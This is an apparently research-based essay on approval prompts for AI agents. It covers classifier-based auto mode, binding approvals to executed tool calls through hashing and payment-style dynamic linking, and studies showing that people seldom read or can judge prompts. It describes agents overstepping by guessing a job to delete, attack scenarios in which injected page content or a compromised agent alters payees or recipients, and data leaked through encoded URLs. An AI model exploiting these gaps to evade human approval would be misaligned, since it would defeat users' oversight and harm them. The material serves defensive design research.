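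This result is close to the argument for showing exact values in approval prompts. The reviewer did best when it saw the user's request and the exact call, but not the agent's account of what it was doing. The reviewer was a model, though, and people might respond differently. Unlike a model, they can get bored with long commands, and they may need some explanation to understand one at all.

The classifier can also require exact values from the user. If it blocks a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared code project, the user has to name the branch to clear the block, according to Anthropic's documentation. Writing "you can force-push" isn't enough, and her approval normally covers only one action. The classifier also blocks a command to delete a whole folder if the folder's name is given as a variable whose value it can't determine. Claude can try again with the actual path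 written out. For some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service, no message clears the block, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

In these cases, the user of auto mode types the value, such as a branch name, instead of reading it in a prompt as usual. That may be safer, because typing a branch name requires her to think about which branch she means, while she could click "Yes" without reading anything. But she does this only after the classifier flags a problem, and she normally sees no prompt for actions it allows.

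If Claude Code sent the bookkeeper's email through an outside tool, the classifier would receive her instruction to "send our auditor a summary" and a call addressed to d.reyes@harlow-audit.example. It wouldn't receive the contact list the address came from, because that was a tool's result, and it couldn't detect that the firm had changed auditors. It might still block the call because Claude had chosen the recipient. In an example from Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block that kind of guess.

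In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the auto mode classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had permitted. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force push. The user would know at once that she hadn't meant that, but auto mode doesn't ask her.

### Displays by product and action

The dates below are those of the surveys, hands-on tests and vendor documents. Several of these products change from month to month.

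| Product | Action | What the user sees | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Shell command | The raw command (exact value) | April 2026, Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | File edit | A diff (exact value) | April 2026, Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Shell command | Usually no prompt; a classifier decides | November 2026, Anthropic |
| Claude in Chrome, older panel, manual mode | Starting a task | A plan (paraphrase) and a list of sites | August 2026, Anthropic |
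| Claude in Chrome | Purchase | A refusal, according to the permissions guide | August 2026, Anthropic |
| Claude chatbot, "Needs approval" | Creating an email draft | Sometimes no prompt | June–July 2026, Michael and Roesner |
| Claude Cowork | Deleting local files | The kind of action and the folder (category with a limit) | May–June 2026, Michael and Roesner |
| ChatGPT Actions | Call to an outside service | A request with no context (no values) | April 2026, Wang and colleagues |
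| ChatGPT agent mode | Opening Gmail in the remote browser | No prompt | May–June 2026, Michael and Roesner |
| ChatGPT, when its data check finds a risk | Sending conversation data to a third party | The information (exact value), or a block | 2026, OpenAI |
| Codex | Crossing the sandbox boundary | A request for a specific wider permission | April 2026, Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | Widening the agent's permissions | The command and an explanation of the risk (exact value with added text) | April 2026, Wang and colleagues |
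| Manus, default setting | Terminal command | A request with no context (no values) | April 2026, Wang and colleagues |

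## Making the approval match the action that runs

A prompt that shows the exact recipient, address or amount protects the user only if the tool then uses the value shown. Designers of digital signatures and payment systems faced the same problem long before AI agents, and the proposals for agents borrow from both.

### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a string that software computes from a secret key and the exact bits of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer's key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the file since. But the signer relies on a program to display the file, and a faulty or malicious program could show her one contract while she signs another.

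Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the content shown to a signer match the content they sign. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency apply the same idea by showing the transaction on their own screens.

The match between what people see and what they sign can never be perfect. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong" in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, because the signer sees only one of several possible representations of the bits. In *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, Soderstrom (2014) proposes narrowing the gap by having people sign exactly the visual impression they were shown. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that security depends on the computer that runs the signing software, as well as on the strength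 of the signature algorithm. The signer may not control that computer, and if someone tampers with it, she could become liable for something she never agreed to.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law has a narrower version of the principle, known as dynamic linking. It applies to remote electronic payments for which the bank or other provider must check the payer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a registered phone. The check produces an authentication code. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets four requirements:

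1. The provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when initiating the payment.
3. The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and to the identity of that payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. Otherwise, a code could be specific to a payment the payer never saw. Under Article 4, the code must be impossible to forge, and the provider may accept it only once.

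When a payer approves a batch of payments together, a special rule requires the code to be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Read literally, the rule wouldn't stop someone from dividing the same total differently among the same payees.

Providers can also skip the check for some payments, including remote payments of up to €30 (within limits on their running total or number) and payments to anyone on a list of trusted payees that the payer has already approved.

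Article 5 still applied in November 2026, but the European Union is replacing the law around it. The Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). On 19 November, The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) still listed the European Parliament's adoption as outstanding. According to Mondaq's *The Third Payment Services Directive And Payment Services Regulation*, the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest. Zammit and Savona report that the compromise text keeps the core requirement for multi-factor authentication. PwC Legal expects most of the detailed technical standards 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force.

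### One payment, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper pays a €1,200 invoice from her auditor, Harlow Audit, on her bank's website and approves the payment in an app on her phone.

1. She enters the payee and the amount on the website, and her browser sends them to the bank.
2. The bank prepares the payment and sends its details to the app, which shows "€1,200 to Harlow Audit".
3. She approves with her fingerprint. The phone is something she has, and the fingerprint is something she is.
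4. The app computes a code from a secret key, the amount, the payee and a number that belongs to this payment alone.
5. Just before sending the money, the bank computes the code again from the payment it is about to make. It pays only if the two codes match.

Binding an approval to the payment details protects against changes made after the approval. If malware changes the payee after the bookkeeper approves, the bank's code no longer matches hers and the payment fails, even if she never looked at the screen. But if malware in her browser changed the payee before the bank received it, the app shows a stranger's name, and the codes match because both are based on the stranger's details. Errors made before the approval get through unless the customer compares the details on the display with the payment she intended.

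Banks can do this in different ways. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the regulation doesn't specify a technical solution and that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods.

### The same steps for a tool call

An agent's tool call can contain many more values than a payee and an amount, but the method carries over.

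1. **Hold the pending call.** Software outside the agent's control intercepts the call after the model writes it. The agent must have no other route to the tool, or it could act without asking.
2. **Put the call in a standard form.** Two calls can mean the same thing but list their arguments in a different order or use different spacing. The software removes such differences so that they don't trigger a second prompt. It has to keep every difference that matters, though. If it kept only the digits of an amount, for instance, €12.00 and €1200 would look the same.
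3. **Generate the display from the standard form.** The agent must not be able to change this display, cover it or answer it.
4. **Store a fingerprint with the approval.** A hash function turns text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives it too.
5. **Compare just before execution.** The software computes the fingerprint of the call it is about to run, and runs the call only if the two match.

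If H is the hash function and S puts a call in standard form, the final check is:

H(S(call about to run)) = H(S(call the person approved))

If the agent changed the attachment in the bookkeeper's email, the fingerprints would no longer match. An approval should also expire after one use, so that the agent can't reuse it to send the same email to the auditor again.

The check covers only what the standard form contains. If someone replaces the contents of q3-invoice-summary.pdf and keeps the name, the call stays the same. Lecture slides from UT Austin address this by including a fingerprint of the content in the proposal. In their example, an agent proposes publishing a make-up quiz. The proposal lists the quiz, the one student who will take it, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and preconditions, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. The fingerprint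 prevents anyone from swapping the questions after approval, but a person still has to open the file to judge whether the questions are any good.

### When the same call has a different effect

Even an identical call can have a different effect if something changes between approval and execution. For example, the bookkeeper might approve an email to a mailing list, auditors@harlow-audit.example, and someone might then add a member to the list before the email is sent. The fingerprints would still match, but the email would also go to the new member.

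*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent". It tested 1,377 actions that language models proposed in four controlled environments. In 7.8% of cases, approving the tool, the session or the arguments led to unsafe effects that were broader than the approved ones. The rate depends heavily on the tools, because there were many more opportunities for stale consent with tools that refer to things indirectly, as a mailing list does.

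The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, does a trial run to find the action's effect, then asks the user to approve that effect. Just before execution, it checks that the real effect doesn't go beyond what the user approved. In these experiments, EffectGuard let through no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless actions. However, it needs tools that support a trial run, which for an email to a mailing list would mean listing every current member.

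Commands such as `python script.py` have a similar weakness, because the script or the files it loads can change after the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes records that name the command but omit the further effects it triggers. Some products now tie the approval to one script named in the command, but not to anything that script depends on.

### Why a specific paraphrase still fails

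When an agent writes its own approval prompt, the prompt is a paraphrase of the action, even if it names an exact file and recipient. The details usually match the pending call because the same model wrote both, but no software ensures that they do. Attackers can also make an approval prompt misdescribe an action.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the difference in symbols. Let θ(a) be the true values of action *a*, such as its recipient and amount, and let σ be the description on the screen. A conventional confirmation for a browser agent computes

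σ = f(ℓ, m)

where ℓ is a label from the web page and *m* is text from the model. The true values don't appear on the right-hand side, so the recipient can change while σ stays the same. A faithful display computes

σ = g(θ(a), I)

where *I* is the user's own instruction. If g shows the recipient, a different recipient has to produce a different description.

If the prompt shows a paraphrase of the call, adding a fingerprint doesn't prove that the person saw the action that ran. Fingerprinting the paraphrase proves only that nobody has edited it, while fingerprinting the call proves that the pending call is the one that ran, but the person never saw that call. Software could check that the address in the paraphrase matches the one in the call, but it would have to read the address from the call to do so, and might as well display it.

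### Consent integrity for coding agents

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapts the signature principle to coding agents and names the resulting property consent integrity. A system has this property if four conditions hold for every consequential action:

1. **Truthful rendering.** Trusted software computes the display from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
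2. **Faithfulness.** The display brings out the facts that matter for security. These include where data will go, whether the action runs code from the network, and whether it reads passwords, destroys something for good, gains extra privileges or writes outside the project folder.
3. **Trusted path.** The prompt and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
4. **Binding.** No other action can run under the approval.

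Describing an action accurately in an approval prompt is much harder for commands than for payments. A payer understands an amount and a payee, but a command may run a script that starts several other programs. No software can work out the effect of every command, and compiled programs are especially hard to inspect.

Weng therefore proposes a weaker, achievable version, in which the display shows every relevant fact the software can establish and marks anything else as uninspectable. The software then never presents an action as safe merely because it could not analyze that action. The goal is zero "silent approval bypasses", in which a security-relevant action runs without the system showing the relevant fact or flagging the action.

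The prototype decodes obscured commands, reads local scripts that a command would run, and tracks which files came from the network. If it classifies an action as harmless, it allows it without a prompt. Otherwise, it shows the real command and any danger it found, and labels the agent's own description as untrusted text. Each approval is valid only for an action with the same hash as the one approved.

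Weng built the analysis, the display and the binding between the approval and the action, but assumed that every action passes through the mediating software and that the agent can't tamper with the prompt. A real product would need an operating-system sandbox to guarantee that no action bypasses that software.

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. One documents how people can misuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other gives examples of normal use. The percentages below are calculated from Weng's counts.

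| Prototype's response | Misuse (1,330 commands) | Normal use (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marking the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the misuse, but it labeled most of those commands only as "uninspectable". Normal commands received that label even more often, although the rates aren't strictly comparable because the collections cover different mixes of programs. A user who saw "uninspectable" on almost every ordinary command would learn very little from it and would have to judge the raw command herself.

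Weng traces the difficulty to the list of programs the software trusts. Every misuse that passed without a prompt used a trusted program, so a shorter list would stop more misuse. However, 83.4% of the normal commands were uninspectable only because their program wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce those prompts but let more misuse through. Better analysis helps somewhat, and one round of improvements had already cut the silent passes from 15% to 10%.

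The binding caused far fewer problems. The prototype refused all three actions that Weng substituted after approval. Weng calls this a demonstration of correctness, because a changed action has a different hash by design. The tests involved no people, and Weng leaves open whether users would understand an accurate display.

### The Verifiable Action Card for browser agents

Irshad and colleagues apply the same principle to browser agents, which click buttons and submit forms while logged in as the user. A browser makes faithfulness easier to achieve, because a form that is about to go out often contains the recipient and amount in readable text. Their Verifiable Action Card has five components:

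1. **Provenance fencing** labels everything the model reads as coming from the user or from the web page. The model may ignore the labels, so the design doesn't rely on them alone.
2. **The ground-truth action descriptor** is a record that trusted code makes by reading the form itself before an action that may be irreversible. It contains the kind of action, the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file.
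3. **The out-of-band, default-deny card** displays that record in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it. The most prominent button is "Deny", and the card shows whether the values came from the user or the page.
4. **Provenance-aware risk gating** decides which actions need confirmation. It marks an action as elevated risk if the user's instruction didn't mention the amount or an outside recipient, or if she had asked only for information.
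5. **Execution binding** stores the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the outgoing request. If either has changed, the browser stops the action and shows the card again.

If the bookkeeper's agent used webmail, the card could show the auditor's address and the name of the attachment. The descriptor has no field for the body of the email, so the card wouldn't show a mistake there.

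The binding is also narrower than Weng's, which covers the whole action. Irshad and colleagues mention the kind of action and the destination site as further values to compare, but not the file. On that description, the agent could swap the attachment after approval without triggering a new prompt. However, comparing fewer values avoids unnecessary prompts when web pages change details that don't matter to the user, which they often do.

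### What the card's evaluation measured

Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser agent and tested it in 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks. In one attack, the agent would pay far more than the $20 the user had authorised. In another, the payee changed after approval. The test server recorded what it received, so an agent couldn't get credit for a task it only claimed to have done.

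They compared the card with no confirmation at all and with an ordinary confirmation whose wording came from the web page. They also tried the card without provenance fencing. These are the combined results for five models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Worded from the page | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
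| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% |

The confirmation card had little effect on task completion and never wrongly blocked a legitimate task. The agent itself probably caused most of the failures on legitimate tasks, since it failed about as often without confirmation.

Attack success ranged from 68% to 100% without the card, depending on the model, and was 0% with it. Elsewhere the paper gives the range without the card as 80% to 100%, which is incorrect because the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 68%. Gemini accounted for 133 of the 293 trials, which brought the combined rate below 80%. The 100% rate comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven trials.

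A short program answered every prompt in place of a user. When shown the card, it refused if the card showed elevated risk and approved otherwise, without checking the recipient or the amount. The 0% therefore means that the risk rules or the binding stopped every attack the agents attempted in these scenarios. Because the program read and acted on every warning, the experiment assumed the human part of the catch rate in the earlier formula instead of measuring it.

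Another problem with the comparison is that, unlike the ordinary confirmation, the card gave the program a warning to obey. With the ordinary confirmation, the program refused only if the prompt contained one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the user's instruction. The warning could therefore explain some of the difference between 72% and 0%, all of which Irshad and colleagues attribute to the more faithful display. A fairer test would show the card without its warning, to an approver that had to judge the values.

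The perfect record on legitimate tasks also depends on the choice of tasks. Irshad and colleagues designed them so that a correctly working gate wouldn't block them, for example by having the user name the recipient. The bookkeeper wrote only "our auditor", so her instruction doesn't contain the correct address. The card would mark the address as elevated risk, and the programmed approver would refuse a legitimate email. A real bookkeeper might recognise the address and approve the email, but after enough false warnings she might start ignoring them. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can flag a legitimate recipient whom the user only implied.

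Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers. Replacing the agent's description with a display generated from the call raised the catch rate from 0.30 to 0.98. They did not test human approvers.

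## Whether people read the prompt

Even if a prompt shows the exact address from the pending call and binds the approval to it, a misaddressed email will still go out if the bookkeeper clicks "Allow" without looking. The chance that the person reads what the prompt shows is the second term in the formula for catching a wrong value.

### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in its account of how it built auto mode. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97% and argued that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it.

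Let *u* be the share of requests that the user doesn't want, *g* the chance that she approves a request she wants, and *b* the chance that she approves one she doesn't want. Then:

approval rate = (1 − u) × g + u × b

The unsafe approval rate is *b*. Very different users can produce the same overall figure, as these invented examples show:

| User | Unwanted requests (u) | Wanted requests approved (g) | Unwanted requests approved (b) | Approval rate |
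|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Reads nothing, refuses now and then | 7% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Reads everything, refuses too readily | 1% | 94% | 0% | 93% |

A log of clicks gives only the last column of the table. If 7% of Claude Code's requests were unwanted, perfectly careful users would approve 93% of them. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case careful users should approve nearly all of them.

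The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may make fewer requests that people object to. Standing permissions also complicate the comparison, because someone who has already allowed routine commands sees a different mix of prompts from someone who hasn't.

To measure *b*, a researcher has to plant requests that she knows are bad and count how many people approve them.

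### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human reviewers tested whether people read the prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it was harmless.

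Only 143 testers refused (the 13.6% reported earlier), so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%, even though the prompt showed the exact command.

In the formula, the chance of showing the value was 1, so 0.136 is roughly the chance of reading multiplied by the chance of recognition. That means about 14% of testers read the command if everyone who read it recognised the danger, or about 27% if only half of them did. The study can't separate the two chances, although testers hired for coding work should have found a "clearly dangerous" command fairly easy to recognise.

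The change in refusals over a session is better evidence of whether people read the prompt. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People don't forget within an afternoon what a dangerous command looks like, so the most likely explanation is that they paid less attention. Some of the drop could also be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the group that reached 50.

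In the earlier example of an agent with 10 high-stakes and 90 low-stakes actions, asking about all 100 caught more wrong values only if people read at least two-thirds as large a share of the prompts as they did when asked about 10. If the refusal rate stayed at 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the next 50, the average would be 11%, or 65% of the early rate, which is just below the break-even point. Attention probably starts to fall before the fiftieth prompt, so the true average would be lower. On these figures, asking about all 100 actions would catch slightly fewer wrong values than asking about 10, and would interrupt people ten times as often.

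The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also commissioned the study while making the case for a feature that replaces human review. Still, 13.6% would be reassuring only if the bias were very large.

### When people do refuse

People outside the software industry did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar work and an airport trip. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 that were necessary for the tasks and 7 that went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

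One group of 34 people had to answer a prompt for every action. They approved 96 of 238 requests that went beyond the task, or 40.3%, while 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead. People who didn't read the prompts would have approved both kinds of request at about the same rate, so many of these participants must have been reading them.

The 40.3% also overstates inattention. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers might welcome it. Without that item, the group approved 66 of 204 requests, or 32%. Some of those approvals may also have come from people who read about a $25 lounge pass and decided they'd like one. Yan therefore separates what the task authorised from what the participant prefers.

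One group refused about 60% of planted requests, and another refused 14%. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Yan's participants saw 18 plain-language prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, and their only task was to supervise the agent. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and saw raw commands.

The share of bad requests also differed. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation went beyond the task, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command. Someone who has just refused two bad requests has a reason to read the next one. Hossain and colleagues, who made half of the requests in their own study malicious, warn that when violations are rare, the main risk becomes habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly. Bad requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in either Yan's or Hossain's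 experiment, so both experiments probably overstate how much attention people pay to prompts.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful reading. In a second group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, slightly more than the group that answered every prompt. A third group set their own rules beforehand and saw an average of 10.9 prompts. They approved 66.8% of the requests they saw that went beyond the task, but Yan cautions against a direct comparison because their rules determined which requests reached them.

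People may assume that a request is more likely to be fine if it has passed through a filter, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. The result is evidence against the simple view that people have a fixed amount of attention, which a designer can concentrate on a few prompts just by removing the others.

### What practitioners say they read

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could tick more than one answer.

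Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. A third (33.6%) said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look for one item: 31.8% check the named file, and 25.2% look at the command or the title.

People can therefore read one part of a prompt and skip another. A bookkeeper who always checks the file name would notice the full ledger attached to an email, but might miss a stranger's address on the line above. To estimate how often people will catch an error, a designer needs to know how often they read the specific value that could be wrong.

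In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. But a person has to read at least part of a request to find it unexpected, and some errors look routine, such as an email addressed to last year's auditor or a payment with one wrong digit in the account number. People who rely on a request looking odd will tend to miss these errors, which literal-value prompts are supposed to reveal.

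Familiarity makes some people less careful, and a third of respondents said this had happened to them over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring", and added that there were too many requests to go through. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third interviewee said the interruptions defeat the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

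Even so, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. Salerno and colleagues report no reasons for this preference, but two of their interviews suggest one. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another granted full permission and found that the agent sometimes created extra files. Someone with that experience might want to be asked every time, whether or not they read every prompt closely.

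These habits are all self-reported, and the answers depend on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Both numbers look high next to the 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, although the two groups may differ. The survey is more useful for learning where people look than how often.

### Noticing that something is wrong

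A person who isn't reading prompts closely might still notice from the rest of the agent's work that something has gone wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often this happens. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave each three tasks to complete with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The nine possible tasks ranged from replying to email to assessing code. Nobody had told the participants that the study concerned security, so they thought about finishing the work.

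Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start of the session, a small reminder next to every response from the agent, or a dialog that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious. The dialog stopped work until the participant acknowledged it.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The share who answered "yes" or "unsure" was 8.6% with the opening notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting dialog. Only 24% of the people who got the opening notice remembered seeing it.

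These rates are low even though the measure was generous. Participants could count as having noticed without doing anything about it, and the question included a hint that something might be wrong. With the opening notice, only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack.

The comparison between warnings is less reliable. Li and colleagues describe three balanced groups of about 100 people, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the results are right, the reminder and the interrupting dialog differ by three people, 12 against 15. Every task also contained an attack, so an alert that made people more suspicious of everything would have scored well.

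The benefit of interrupting people varied a lot with the task:

| Task | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with interrupting dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question by web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Reviewing and replying to email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A person can look over a cover letter quickly, but checking an itinerary or the authenticity of an email takes much longer. An interruption gets her to stop, but she may not go on to check if checking is tedious. This suggests putting the comparison in the approval prompt itself. For instance, the prompt could show the bookkeeper the address her firm last used for the auditor next to the one in the pending call.

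The reminders and dialogs also often made people trust the agent more when they noticed nothing wrong. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An approval prompt could similarly reassure people that the agent is being supervised, even though they are the ones who have to supervise it.

None of this tested approval prompts. The interrupting dialog appeared only when the system had already found something suspicious, whereas an approval prompt usually interrupts a harmless action. That should make approval prompts easier to ignore.

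### Phones, consent boxes and browser warnings

The studies of AI agents are all recent, but researchers have documented similar behaviour in other software for well over a decade.

Android phones used to list an app's permissions when someone installed it, and the person could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both parts of the 2012 study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Egelman, one of the researchers, reported in his slides (2012) that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

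The laboratory figure of 17% is rough because it represents only about four of 25 people. It is interesting mainly because it matches the 17.5% of survey respondents who said they looked. People don't always exaggerate how much they read, at least when they aren't embarrassed to admit they don't read.

The Android screens listed broad categories of permission, such as "Send SMS messages", before the app had done anything. People may have ignored them partly because they offered so little to judge. A prompt that shows the exact recipient, address or amount gives people more reason to look, but it also appears far more often than people install new apps.

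In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* reported a much larger experiment, which tested 12 variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. People were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that most people click past when installing software. The researchers took response times and use of the online help as signs of a considered answer.

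On their interpretation, years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. If so, the layout of an approval prompt matters as well as its contents. An agent that shows the same box 50 times a day, when "Allow" is nearly always the safe answer, trains its user in the same way, until she responds to the familiar box and not to the recipient, which may change from one prompt to the next.

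Later experiments on cookie notices confirm that small changes in layout affect people's answers. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to interact with a notice in the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

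Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, also randomised cookie banners. Without any manipulative design, users accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Putting some options behind extra clicks pushed people strongly towards whatever was easier to reach. Approval prompts also add a click when they show a short summary that expands to reveal the exact recipient, address or amount. If people treat these details as they treat cookie settings, many will never open them and will see only the summary.

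However, accepting cookies isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who wants to read an article may not care about tracking, and any harm from a wrong answer is small and distant. The cookie studies show how layout steers people who care little about the question, and a person approving a payment from her own account should care more.

Browser warnings show that people don't ignore every prompt. Hossain and colleagues cite a large field study of these warnings, published by Akhawe and Felt in 2013, for the finding that their effectiveness depends strongly on design. Designers can therefore influence whether people habitually click through. But browser warnings appear when the browser has detected a specific problem, such as a site suspected of distributing malware, while a client that asks about every outgoing email does so without any such signal.

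### Making people handle the value

If people don't reliably read a value, a designer can require them to do something with it. The simplest version draws attention to the field that determines whether the action is safe. The prompt might show the recipient in large type, or keep the "Allow" button inactive until the bookkeeper clicks the address. She could still click without thinking, but she would have to find the address first.

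If every prompt highlights the recipient, people get used to the highlight too. A client could instead highlight only what is new, such as an address the firm has never written to. That keeps the highlight rare, an advantage browser warnings also have, but it won't flag last year's auditor, whose address is in the firm's records.

A stronger requirement is to make the person type the value, but its effect depends heavily on where she gets the value. Suppose the prompt shows "€1,200 to account ending 4471" and asks the bookkeeper to retype the amount. She can copy "1200" correctly without thinking about whether it is right. If the invoice says €120, she has copied the error. Retyping makes it likely that she saw each digit, so it should raise the chance that she reads the amount. But it doesn't require her to compare the amount with the invoice, which would raise the chance that she recognizes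 the error.

Now suppose the prompt hides the amount and she has to enter it from the invoice. The client compares her entry with the amount in the pending call and stops the payment if they differ. If she types 120 and the call contains 1,200, the software catches the error even if she doesn't notice it. This works because her entry comes from a source other than the agent. Auto mode's requirement that a user name the branch before a force push works similarly, provided she doesn't copy the name from the agent's last message.

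Number matching, a common feature of login approvals, shows the difference. When someone signs in on a computer, the login page displays a short number, which the account owner must enter in an app on her phone. If the app only asked her to tap "Approve", an attacker who had stolen her password could start a login and hope she tapped it out of habit. Number matching stops her from approving the login by reflex, because the number appears only on the attacker's screen. The attacker would have to trick her into entering it, for instance by phoning her and reading it out.

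The number works because the bookkeeper sees it when she logs in herself but not when an attacker tries to log in as her. An agent's action, however, normally takes place in the user's own session. If the client displayed "42" beside the pending email and asked her to enter it, she would see the same number whether the email was going to the auditor or to a stranger. Typing it would show that she was present and would prevent some accidental clicks, but it wouldn't show that she had read the address.

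A designer could derive the number from the call, so that a different recipient produced a different number. That would tie the user's answer to one particular action, much as dynamic linking does for payments. The user still couldn't tell from the number whether the recipient was right, so she would have to compare the address itself with something she trusts.

All of these steps take time. The people in Yan's study who answered every prompt spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. If typing a value added 10 seconds to each prompt (an invented figure), the total would more than double to 322 seconds. If only one prompt required typing, the total would be 152 seconds. Requiring typing only for a payment or a permanent deletion is easier to justify, and people should also be less likely to type the value without thinking if they rarely have to do it.

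Entering a value from another source can also cause mistaken refusals. The bookkeeper might mistype an address, or enter an amount without tax when the agent has correctly included it. If this happens often, she will start copying the value from the conversation with the agent, and the check will no longer be independent. And if she looks up the auditor's address in the same outdated contact list the agent used, the two addresses will match and the email will go to the wrong firm.

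## Whether people can judge the value they are shown

A bookkeeper who reads every digit of an account number still can't tell whether the number is wrong unless she has something to compare it with.

### Familiar, checkable and opaque values

A value is familiar if the person already knows what it should be. The bookkeeper knows her manager's email address and roughly what the auditor charges, so she can judge either from memory.

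A value is checkable if the person approving it doesn't know it but can find a trustworthy copy. For example, to judge a supplier's account number, she has to fetch the invoice, trust it and accurately compare its number with the one in the prompt.

A value is opaque to a user who has nothing to compare it with or can't work out what it does. Cryptocurrency addresses, long shell commands and web addresses that contain encoded data are opaque to most people. Suppose an agent asks to open a page whose address ends in `?d=UTMgbGVkZ2Vy`. The last 12 characters are "Q3 ledger" in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. An agent leaking the ledger itself would produce a longer string of the same sort, and few people could tell it from the tracking codes in ordinary links.

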